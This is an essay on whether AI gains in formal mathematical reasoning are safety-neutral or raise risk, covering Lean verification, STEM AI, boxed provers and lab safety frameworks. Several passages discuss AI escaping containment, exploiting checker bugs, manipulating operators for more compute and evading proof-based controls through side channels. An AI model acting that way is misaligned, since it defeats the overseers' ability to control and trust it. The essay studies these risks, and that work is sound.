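# Are gains in AI formal reasoning safety-neutral or do they increase risk?

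## What formal reasoning gains are and what "neutral" would mean

Formal reasoning means solving problems in mathematics and logic whose answers can be checked against fixed rules. The solver may write in ordinary language or in a programming language that a computer checks line by line. In 2025 the best AI systems did this about as well as a very gifted school pupil. An advanced version of Google's Gemini earned a gold-medal score that year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in November a mathematician working with one of these systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.

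People who study the risks of AI disagree about what gains in formal reasoning mean. Some think better mathematical ability is harmless, or even good for safety, while others see it as a warning. A third group holds that the effect depends on which technologies arrive first and who can use them, an idea known as differential progress. These groups disagree partly about the facts and partly because of the word "neutral". A gain in ability is safety-neutral if it leaves the overall chance of serious harm from AI about where it would otherwise have been, but people ask quite different questions to decide whether a gain is neutral.

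### How models learn to prove things

A language model starts by learning to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge of mathematics but an unreliable ability to use it. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead imitates worked examples, often written by a stronger model.

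In a widely used version of this method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, an accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If the model makes 16 attempts and the checker accepts 4, the average is 0.25, so each accepted attempt scores +0.75 and each rejected one −0.25, before rescaling. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. Mathematics can supply problems at every level of difficulty, and checking an answer takes little computation.

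Checkers differ in which errors they catch. The simplest compare the model's final answer with a known one, so they also reward a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an attempt with a gap gets no reward.

### What a checked proof guarantees

A small example shows the effect of this strictness. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog about Lean, gives a short Lean version in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

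That statement is false, so anyone could prove its negation in Lean in a line or so by supplying the zeros, and then announce that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. The check would be sound, since the conclusion follows from Lean's definitions, but it would not concern the theorem Fermat had in mind. No check inside Lean can reveal this, because the mismatch is between the code and a person's intention. The exact statement of what someone wants proved is called the specification, and a proof assistant takes it as given.

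Any mathematician who reads Lean will spot the slip in two lines of code. Slips are harder to spot in the code for large results. When Buzzard wrote, one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's standard library. The month before, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers together. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, and its code proves a corollary instead of the main theorem. Confusion of this kind led to a public registry of Lean-checked mathematics. Tao (2026) introduced the registry in *Palomar* and warned that non-experts find it hard to tell whether a body of Lean code proves what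 its owner says it does.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest test of these checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The volunteers who maintain Lean's library, Mathlib, certified it a day later, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why. Checking the statement was easy because Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly, and several independent checkers then went through the proof.

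That last step guards against faults in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel (the small core that every proof must pass) and in other checkers, once AI models had become good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug when it could not find a proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

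So the logical side of the guarantee is now very strong, and the weak point is the specification. The same is true of theorems about software, since a proof that a program never does certain listed things does not rule out unwanted behavior that the list omits.

### Specialised provers and general models

A specialised prover does little besides mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, takes a formal statement and searches for a proof in Lean. A general model such as Claude or Gemini is also good at mathematics, but it can write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer too. This difference matters for risk because training a general model to be better at mathematics changes the same parameters it uses to write code and make plans, while an improved specialist still only returns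 proofs.

General models, or unreleased models from the companies that make them, produced most of the main results of 2026:

- Alpöge used Claude for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast that Quanta Magazine drew between his months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.
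- An internal Anthropic model translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, as Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives its size as 13 million lines in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about 500,000 lines, had taken some 20 years of human labour.
- OpenAI used an unreleased model and 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).
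- Google DeepMind's recent work in number theory came from an internal version of Gemini 4, which ran inside a system of cooperating agents called Cogentic under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* describes.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's newest topology result came from a general system or a specialist one. The company credits an unnamed internal model, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), and that description fits both equally well. Companies that focus on formal mathematics, such as Math Inc. and Axiom, have mostly drawn attention for putting known theorems into Lean.

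By 5 December 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, which describes where a function tied to the prime numbers equals zero, had been proved. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of number systems. Two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture using a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI gave two proofs, and Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that only one of them exists in Lean so far. One Lean proof is enough to establish the result. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open. Forecasters had expected much less. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's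 most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" is commonly used in a moral sense. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that technology is in theory morally neutral, since people can put it to good and bad uses, though they add that it sharpens old moral dilemmas and creates new ones. This sense has little to do with risk, because a tool with no purpose of its own can still make a disaster far more or less likely. Safety-neutrality concerns that likelihood, and three separate questions bear on it.

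Mathematical ability is *neutral in itself* if access to a sealed system that only receives mathematical statements and returns proofs would give nobody a materially better means of causing serious harm. This seems clearly true for most of mathematics, such as the study of the four-dimensional sphere. The main exception is cryptography, where new mathematics can itself be a method of attack.

Mathematical training is *neutral in its side effects* if it doesn't make a model better at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that mathematics stays separate from other abilities. He told The Washington Post that some AI companies chose mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". Williams also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the skill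 behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model with it might still struggle to plan a wedding.

People often confuse two claims about gains in mathematics. The first is that training on mathematics improves other abilities, which researchers call transfer. The second is that something else drives the gains in both. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A canary warns of gas but doesn't produce it, so if mathematical ability is only a warning sign, a company that stopped training on mathematics would lose the warning without reducing the danger. Yudkowsky's second comparison, to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, is a stronger claim because it treats mathematical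 ability as raw material for something worse.

In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the mathematician Daniel Litt said he thought the main obstacle to automating research mathematics was the same as for automating anything else, which was that models could not complete a task that takes a person six months. He was speaking when models still worked at the level of contest problems, so his picture of their ability is long out of date. But if he was right about the obstacle, whatever has since let models do research mathematics should also help them with other long projects, including harmful ones.

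**Does it help protection more than harm?** Better provers may also protect people, for instance by showing that a piece of software is free of a whole class of flaws. As a rough sum, write the change in risk as

ΔR = D + S − P

where D is the harm that the ability makes possible directly, S is the harm from other abilities that come with it, and P is the harm that its protective uses prevent. The gain is *neutral on balance* if ΔR is close to zero. That can happen because all three terms are small, in which case the verdict is fairly secure. It can also happen because large terms cancel, and then the verdict lasts only as long as the protection arrives in time and reaches the people who need it.

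People who say that theorems are harmless are talking about D, while those who say that the training is dangerous are usually talking about S, so both can be right. The answer also depends on what a company would otherwise have done. Training on mathematics may lower risk compared with spending the same computing power on training models to hack, but it compares less favorably with training nothing.

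### What the companies' safety frameworks track

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that call for extra safeguards once a model reaches them. These frameworks show which abilities the companies consider dangerous and which they consider ordinary. The companies revise them often. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all set thresholds for several abilities, but not for mathematics.

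OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 sets thresholds for the same four kinds of weapon and for AI research, and monitors cyber operations without a formal threshold. Of the three, Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a threshold for reasoning, with an exploratory approach to models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

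OpenAI's document lists an ability only if, among other things, it has a plausible route to severe harm and the company can measure the risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Proving theorems has no obvious route to such harm on its own. In effect, the frameworks treat mathematics as neutral in itself and rely on tests of hacking and AI research to detect its side effects.

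Under those 2025 rules, a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis without crossing any threshold. That is reasonable if the tests of hacking and research skill detect a dangerous model as soon as it exists. If mathematical ability tends to develop some months before those skills, the companies gave up an early warning when they chose not to set a mathematics threshold.

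## The case that mathematical gains are harmless or help safety

People who are not worried about gains in AI mathematics make two claims. The first is that a system that only does mathematics has few ways to cause harm, and that anyone can check its answers without trusting it. The second is that making proofs easier to produce will make AI safer, because safety depends on guarantees more than AI progress depends on them. These claims support each other less than they seem to, since the lack of information about the world that would make a mathematical system harmless also limits what it can do for safety.

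### A system that knows only mathematics

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a model would never learn how people think, so it would be much worse at deceiving them.

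Hubinger did not think the training goal was safe in itself. He expected that the best possible solver of such problems would come into conflict with people, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. The hope was that a model which never considers the outside world would never reach that point. He also saw a gap in the plan, since a model thinking only about its own problems might still build another model that thinks about other things.

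Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives the fuller argument for keeping information about people out of training. It defines a human model as any part of a system that predicts what people want, approve of or do. A system trying to hide its activity from its overseers would need to predict their mistakes, and a good human model would let it do so. Human models also make ordinary programming errors more dangerous. If a bug reverses a system's goal, a system designed to solve puzzles fails to solve them, but one designed to satisfy human preferences works to frustrate them.

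In a later exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, commenters disagreed about how strong this protection is. Defenders of a narrow mathematics assistant argued that nothing in the axioms of arithmetic implies that computers or people exist, so a system trained on pure mathematics could not plan an escape. A critic answered that nobody knows how to secure computers even against other people, and that an AI might need to know very little about the world to break out of its software and infect the machine of a developer who logged in to fix it. A defender then settled for a weaker claim, that at the same level of risk, a narrow assistant could become better at mathematics than a system that also knew about computers and people.

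The weaker claim is plausible but hard to apply to AI in 2026. General language models produced most of the year's main results, and they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and code. *Thoughts on Human Models* warned that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to form human models than one trained in an artificially generated world. Claude can prove theorems, but it has also learned a great deal about people, software and AI companies. An argument that relies on the AI's ignorance therefore covers, at most, a specialised prover such as AlphaProof.

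In a 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the main counterargument to keeping information about people out of an AI's training was that people who watch and correct an AI's thinking inevitably teach it about themselves. Developers who insist on an AI that knows nothing about people would therefore have to give up that kind of oversight.

### Answers that nobody has to take on trust

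The other half of the harmlessness claim is about checking an AI's work. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI that designs a city's mass transit system. Planners first test it on made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about planners, the designs probably are good. If it has learned what planners approve of, it may have found bad designs that look good. The paper compares the second AI to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

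Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that half of all candidate designs are good, and that planners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

If the AI has learned to make bad designs look so good that planners approve 80% of them, the same calculation gives 0.53, which is barely better than not checking at all.

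A proof assistant has almost no chance of approving a false proof, however much the prover knows about people, so this part of the case also holds for general models. People could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Alpöge or Claude, because the Lean and Mathlib communities could check it independently. The specification is still the weak point. For a transit system, for example, planners would have to state exactly what makes it good.

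*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes how far this kind of checking might go. An AI in a sealed box has to convince a simple checker, and only the checker's verdict gets out. The method relies on interactive proofs, in which the checker asks random questions and a prover defending a false claim would almost certainly get at least one wrong. In principle this works for every problem in PSPACE, roughly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Users could get more detailed answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Each one can halve the remaining possibilities, so 100 are enough to pick out one answer from about 10³⁰. The AI could refuse to cooperate, but it would have almost no chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

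### Safe, but perhaps too weak to matter

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, has considered a "mathematician AGI" that knows all about mathematics and nothing about the real world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He doubts that developers could keep out every clue about the real world, since a system able to reflect on its own construction might guess that somebody had built it. He worries more that he does not know what anyone would use it for. It would produce many interesting proofs, but they would do nothing about other groups still working on AI that acts in the world.

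Byrnes makes a similar point about sealed boxes with a deliberately silly example. Someone could run an AI in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, cut the power, and burn the box without opening it. That AI would be safe but useless. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* likewise argues that people can already build AI that will not destroy the world, and that the hard part is making it "safe and relevant".

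An older dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses the Riemann hypothesis as its example. One speaker proposes a sealed AI that sends proofs to a verifier, which outputs a single 0 or 1 and is then destroyed. The other agrees that this might be safe, but asks how learning whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof would save the world. He guesses that the machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's field only a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. People now have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it has no obvious bearing on whether AI is safe.

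This objection does not show that mathematical AI is dangerous. Byrnes's mathematician does little direct harm and prevents little, so ΔR = D + S − P stays close to zero. This is a fairly secure case for neutrality, but only for a system that has no other abilities.

Hubinger was less comfortable with the result, pointing out that STEM AI could not do research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend (alignment research), because its safety depends on never reasoning about people. It could still speed up other technology, including technology that makes advanced AI easier to build. In that case the world would get more powerful AI without getting better at controlling it.

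One way around the problem is to split the system in two. A 2023 proposal on an AI safety forum pairs a prover trained only on formal mathematics with a language model that turns people's questions into formal statements. Overseers would read the statements and leave the proofs to a proof checker, which would save a great deal of work. Asked which half was more dangerous, one commenter chose the language model by a wide margin, because it has to model the people who write mathematics papers. The split therefore limits the prover's knowledge to mathematics but moves the risk to the language model. The danger is smaller if people write the formal statements themselves, but they have to know which theorems would help.

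### Why proofs might help safety more than AI progress

Yudhister Kumar (not Ramana Kumar) made the most developed case that mathematical gains help safety in May 2026. He started from a forecast that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027, meaning that an OpenAI model would prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than any expert, with perhaps one exception. By December 2026 this forecast looked close to right. AI had settled the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and although P versus NP was still open, no human expert had solved it either.

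Kumar also believed that AI was improving significantly faster at mathematics than at AI research. He cited median forecasts from AI Futures, a forecasting group, of June 2028 for an AI that automates coding and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Those dates are 15 and 21 months after the end of March 2027. The gaps would be shorter if AI took over AI research sooner than the group expected, and they are only as reliable as the forecasts at each end.

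He concluded that for a period, people will probably get better at verifying and understanding AI models faster than the models get better at AI research. Besides the two forecasts, this conclusion depends on someone being able to turn questions about models into theorems, since a machine that proves theorems can't otherwise help people understand models. Kumar treats that conversion as the main obstacle. He thinks it will take tools for writing specifications, ways of getting good proofs and specifications out of AI models, and organisations that can use large sums of money well.

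Kumar knew of almost nobody building the means to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics relevant to safety. He quoted an AI model's estimate that total investment in the few organisations he could name was $105–145 million, of which $79 million came from a single programme, Safeguarded AI. He expected philanthropists to have tens of billions of dollars a year to spend soon, so he considered talent and organisational capacity scarcer than money.

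His last step concerns how hard alignment will be. If it is easy, the methods companies already use may be enough. If it is hard, guarantees matter more, and AI mathematics has just made them easier to produce. The benefit would therefore be largest if alignment is hard, which is when people need it most.

The discussion under Kumar's post adds a reason why safety should gain more than capability. Developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, while a safety measure has to work every time. If each new training idea has a 1% chance of working, a company that tries 500 has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on each use, and the failures are independent, it has only a 0.7% chance of working 500 times in a row.

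A proof suits the second problem because it can cover every case at once, which gives more assurance than any amount of testing. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 essay by an advocate of machine-checked proof, explains this with the natural numbers. A property holds for all of them if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Similar reasoning often works for programs because they are also built from a limited set of pieces by fixed rules.

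The contrast between safety and capability is weaker for everyday faults, because companies often learn from users that a model behaves badly and then fix it, which is also trial and error. Kumar's case is much stronger for failures that people could not reverse, such as a model escaping its developers' control.

### The shortage of well-defined problems

Several commenters doubted that safety researchers had many useful problems to give a theorem prover. One thought there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the arrival of AGI. The commenter added that economists and physicists also have few such problems, and that stating a problem precisely is usually most of the work of solving it.

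Kumar replied that some problems are much harder to state than others. He considers software one of the easier cases because he thinks people can write specifications for it in practice. He places psychology and the properties of minds at the hard end, and grants that they may be central to solving alignment in full. He has most hope for the cases in between. For example, a game theorist could quickly work out what follows from new assumptions, and a moral philosopher could test a theory's consequences before settling on its final form. Among problems about AI itself, he thinks that breaking a neural network into parts with identifiable functions is fairly close to having a mathematical statement.

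This reply is reasonable but concedes a lot. The problems Kumar can already state exactly are mostly about software, and the most important problem may be the furthest from a formal statement.

An obvious hope is to prove that an AI model itself is safe. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* rejects this as a nonstarter, even though its author works on formal methods. It argues that nobody can write an exact specification of human values that a capable optimiser could not exploit, and that proofs of even simple properties take too much computation. It cites work by Gross and colleagues in 2024 on very small language models doing a toy task, where the computation needed for a proof grew almost as the cube of the model's width. At that rate, making a model 100 times wider multiplies the computation by nearly a million. A better prover might find proofs that need less, but the author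 does not expect that to happen in time.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* instead recommends checking what an AI produces. In one arrangement, an AI could affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers. Even if the AI were very capable and quite untrustworthy, the checker would reject any code without a valid proof. This works best for programs that take an input and return an answer. Programs that change files or use networks are much harder to specify, and a very capable AI might also escape through side channels, which are physical effects such as timing that the proof does not describe. The author therefore wants formal proof to be one layer of protection among several. The author is also betting, much as Kumar does, that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes catastrophically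 dangerous.

### Proofs without new ideas

Another commenter on Kumar's post suggested that AI could become superhuman at proving things while remaining poor at inventing mathematical concepts, and that people might not notice for some time. The sign would be problems that AI fails to solve and that people later solve with a new idea. The commenter added that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs more guarantees.

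Kumar agreed about what alignment needs, but argued that people find good definitions partly by testing what follows from bad ones, and that a fast prover speeds up each test. That seems plausible for fields with a mature theory, but less so for fields where nobody yet knows what to define.

With the Riemann proof, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could say why. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that five days after its release, the proof was certified but still had no complete human explanation. For a piece of security software, knowing that it is correct may be all anyone needs. But a researcher who wants to know why one training method produces honest models and another does not would get much less from a proof like this one.

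*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against assuming that formal code is free of sloppiness, citing first-hand experience of writing plenty of good and bad formal code. It is especially critical of plans to train very capable AI by using formal checks to reward "good" reasoning. When a commenter raised this concern, Kumar answered that once provers are good enough, nearly all the remaining sloppiness will come from the specification, and that more data and larger models will fix the rest. The mismatches Buzzard counted in OpenAI's papers suggest the same. If Kumar is right, stronger provers leave the largest source of error in place.

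### Whether better theory also speeds up AI

Kumar claims that theory helps safety more than capability, but it may help capability just as much. One commenter argued that many results in AI theory are just not useful for capability yet. A full understanding of singular learning theory, which studies how neural networks settle on solutions, might lead to better training methods. Theories that explain what happens inside a model might also help developers make it more capable.

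In the discussion, the commenter answered that theory has barely affected the development of deep learning in about twenty years, with a few exceptions such as muP, a method for carrying training settings over from a small model to a large one. The commenter compared this to American economic growth, which did not come from a committee of growth economists.

The historical examples are accurate, but they come from a period when theory was slow and laborious. Kumar's main argument is that this is changing. If proofs become easy to produce, AI companies can produce them too, and they have far more computing power than safety researchers. So even if Kumar is right that safety gains something, his claim that it gains more is the least certain part of his case.

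*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) argues against trying to improve safety by training AI in the conceptual skills that Kumar's critics find missing. Poor judgment and weak conceptual reasoning hold back AI research as well as alignment, so fixing them would probably speed up both. In a detailed reply, one respondent disputes how much the skills overlap. Someone could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu, a language with very few speakers left, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. The respondent thinks a model could similarly improve at moral philosophy without improving much at AI research.

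According to the same reply, AI companies already train their models as hard as they can on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and AI research, so outsiders who work on those skills speed up progress only a little. This helps Kumar's case, because he wants safety researchers to use gains that are coming anyway and does not need anyone to speed them up. His advice can be good even if the gains themselves raise risk.

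Using them well still requires some trust. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* doubts that people should hand alignment research to models that flatter users and sometimes deceive them. A proof checker removes part of this worry, because a dishonest model cannot get a false proof accepted, but it does not help people choose what to prove. The speakers in the MIRI dialogue had already pointed out that an AI allowed to suggest its own theorems has a wide channel for influencing how people design later AI systems. Kumar explicitly assumes that the prover is not scheming against its users. That assumption matters little while people write the specifications, but it matters a great deal if AI models write them too, as he hopes they will at scale.

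## The case that mathematical gains raise risk

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a system that wrote Lean proofs for high-school competition problems. In the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, one reader called this kind of research "very harmful" and wanted it to stop. Another found the complaint strange, arguing that this was some of the best capability research for alignment, and cited Hubinger's STEM AI and *Thoughts on Human Models*. A third replied that, according to the Curry–Howard correspondence, the distance between solving mathematics problems and writing AIs is zero.

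The system in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) was modest. The team collected problem statements of varying difficulty, had the model search for proofs, and retrained it on the proofs it found. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of a standard set of olympiad-style problems, against a previous best of 29.3%. Some readers were unimpressed because one of the showcase proofs was a single line that relied mostly on an existing Lean routine. The argument that the work raised risk was mostly about where such research would lead.

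STEM AI was a poor defence of OpenAI's prover because Hubinger's design depends on a model that never learns about people. According to *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, the prover had first trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of general web text and then on 72 billion tokens of mathematical text, so about four-fifths of its initial training text came from the general web. OpenAI also hoped that its method would speed up automated reasoning in general, so it had no plan to keep the work narrow.

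The critic rejected a suggestion to use the milder phrase "harmful in expectation" and compared the work to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. On this view, taking such risks immediately harms a research community by weakening its norms, even if no disaster follows. This argument applies only if the research is risky to begin with.

### Proofs as programs

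The Curry–Howard correspondence treats a proof as a kind of program. Every program in a language like Lean has a type, which specifies what it takes in and what it returns. Tudor Achim, a founder of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, explains in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…* that a theorem's assumptions are the input type and its conclusion is the output type. Writing a function of that type that Lean accepts proves the theorem.

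Take the statement "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove the statement, one writes a function that swaps the two:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

A program that swaps two pieces of data, such as a name and a phone number, looks almost the same:

`def swapData (A B : Type) : A × B → B × A := fun p => (p.2, p.1)`

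If the author forgot to swap the parts, Lean would reject both lines because the output would have the wrong type. A system that practises writing Lean proofs is therefore practising a form of programming.

Even so, the system might be unable to design an AI. A mathematician is usually content with any proof of a theorem, but a programmer needs a program that does a particular job. Addition, multiplication and a function that always returns 0 all take two whole numbers and return one, so they have the same type. To be sure of getting addition, the programmer has to write a more exact type that describes it. Nobody can write such a description of an intelligent system. Developers find out whether a design works by training it on data and measuring what it does, which takes experiments as well as logic. The correspondence also doesn't show how hard a program is to write, since the swap above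 and any proof of the Riemann hypothesis are both programs in this sense.

The reader who raised Curry–Howard partly conceded this, saying that programming an AI might be a different kind of problem from an olympiad question. An opponent added that "Writing AIs is not running them" and wanted to use the system only as a source of mathematical ideas for alignment. That distinction is correct, but AI companies would have strong reasons to run a promising design.

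### Harmful uses of correct answers

A prover could also do harm if someone misused its answers. In another online discussion, people tried to list the dangers of an AI that takes a formal statement and returns a machine-readable proof. The opening post suggested that people might use it to break cryptography. One commenter said that some answers are dangerous to know, and imagined questions about unsolved physics whose answers would make it easy to build weapons that turn matter directly into energy.

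This kind of harm can happen without any fault in the AI, and a proof checker doesn't prevent it. If anything, the checker helps an attacker by confirming that the method works. Cryptography is the strongest example because the mathematics can itself be the attack. The physics example is weaker because mathematics can show what follows from a theory, but only experiments can show whether the theory describes the real world. A weapon also needs materials and engineering.

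The forum post *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* states the worry more broadly. Its author could not set a limit on the problems that superhuman mathematical reasoning might solve, and so could not rule out that a system capable of it would learn to pursue goals in the real world. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also leaves room for benefits. The author also hoped that automated proof might make an AI's motivations easier to understand.

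### Goals learned from theorems

Some participants in the discussion of theorem-proving dangers worried about the goals the AI itself might develop. Training would reward a model that tries to prove the given statement, but also one that tries to get the checker to accept as many attempts as possible by any available means. The two models behave identically as long as they can only write proofs and the checker has no bugs. Their behavior differs when they can do something else, such as use a network or persuade their operator.

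The opening post gave the examples of an AI manipulating people to get more computing power or to get easier questions. A commenter thought the problem could be much wider. Developers do not understand the systems that machine learning produces, so a preference for solving theorems might turn into preferences about the world in general. The AI might then look for weaknesses in its hardware, its software and its users.

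Eliezer Yudkowsky has drawn an analogy with human evolution, noting that people prove theorems with brains that evolved to chip stone hand axes and deal with other people. He argued that anyone who understood the machinery these tasks share would find it more plausible for skill at theorems to extend to hand axes and manipulation. A critic replied that evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so they had to reuse other abilities. The analogy is therefore weaker evidence about a system that developers train directly on theorems. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed to another difference, which is that genes carry so little information that each person has to relearn what their parents knew about the world. He argued that people would have been much worse at new tasks without that bottleneck. The critic also noted that an AI that plays Pac-Man perfectly is harmless even though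 it affects the world.

These objections are good when the system is a pure prover, but weaker for a general model, which already knows a lot about people and can often use a computer. For a general model, the argument still lacks evidence that training on theorems creates goals that extend beyond the task. Breitner reported that he had seen no agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. That is mildly reassuring, though it concerns cheating a checker, not pursuing goals in the wider world.

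### Proofs that nobody checks

Harm could also come from trusting AI too much. One participant in the same discussion imagined an AI with such a good record that people accept proofs from it that they cannot verify. One of the proofs is wrong, and something important that relies on it breaks. Another participant suggested accepting only proofs that people can check in a reasonable time. The first answered that users would abandon the limit if longer proofs were useful. Even short proofs might arrive faster than people could check them, and people might lose the skill of checking proofs if AI always did it better.

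Lean largely solves the problem of checking long proofs, but somebody still has to read the statements. If one expert needed two days to read the statement of each of the 290 Lean theorems in OpenAI's release, reading them all would take 580 working days, or more than two years.

Proofs in ordinary language don't even get checked by a computer. After mathematicians tried out OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, Yang-Hui He told Scientific American that it had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it said everything so confidently. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns that inaccurate AI-generated drafts take little effort to produce.

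A participant in the online discussion called this "a very mild danger" compared with the risks from other AI models. That seems right for pure mathematics, where a false theorem mostly wastes time. The danger is greater in security software or AI safety, because a proof of the wrong statement could persuade people to drop other precautions.

### General ability as a by-product

For the systems of 2026, the most important argument is that the training that improves their mathematics also gives them general ability. Nate Soares of MIRI took a strong version of this view in a passage that MIRI published with a 2021 discussion. He wrote that "good" theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", and he excluded the bad theorem provers that already existed. AI now proves theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so the next few years should show whether the remaining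 gap is as small as he thought.

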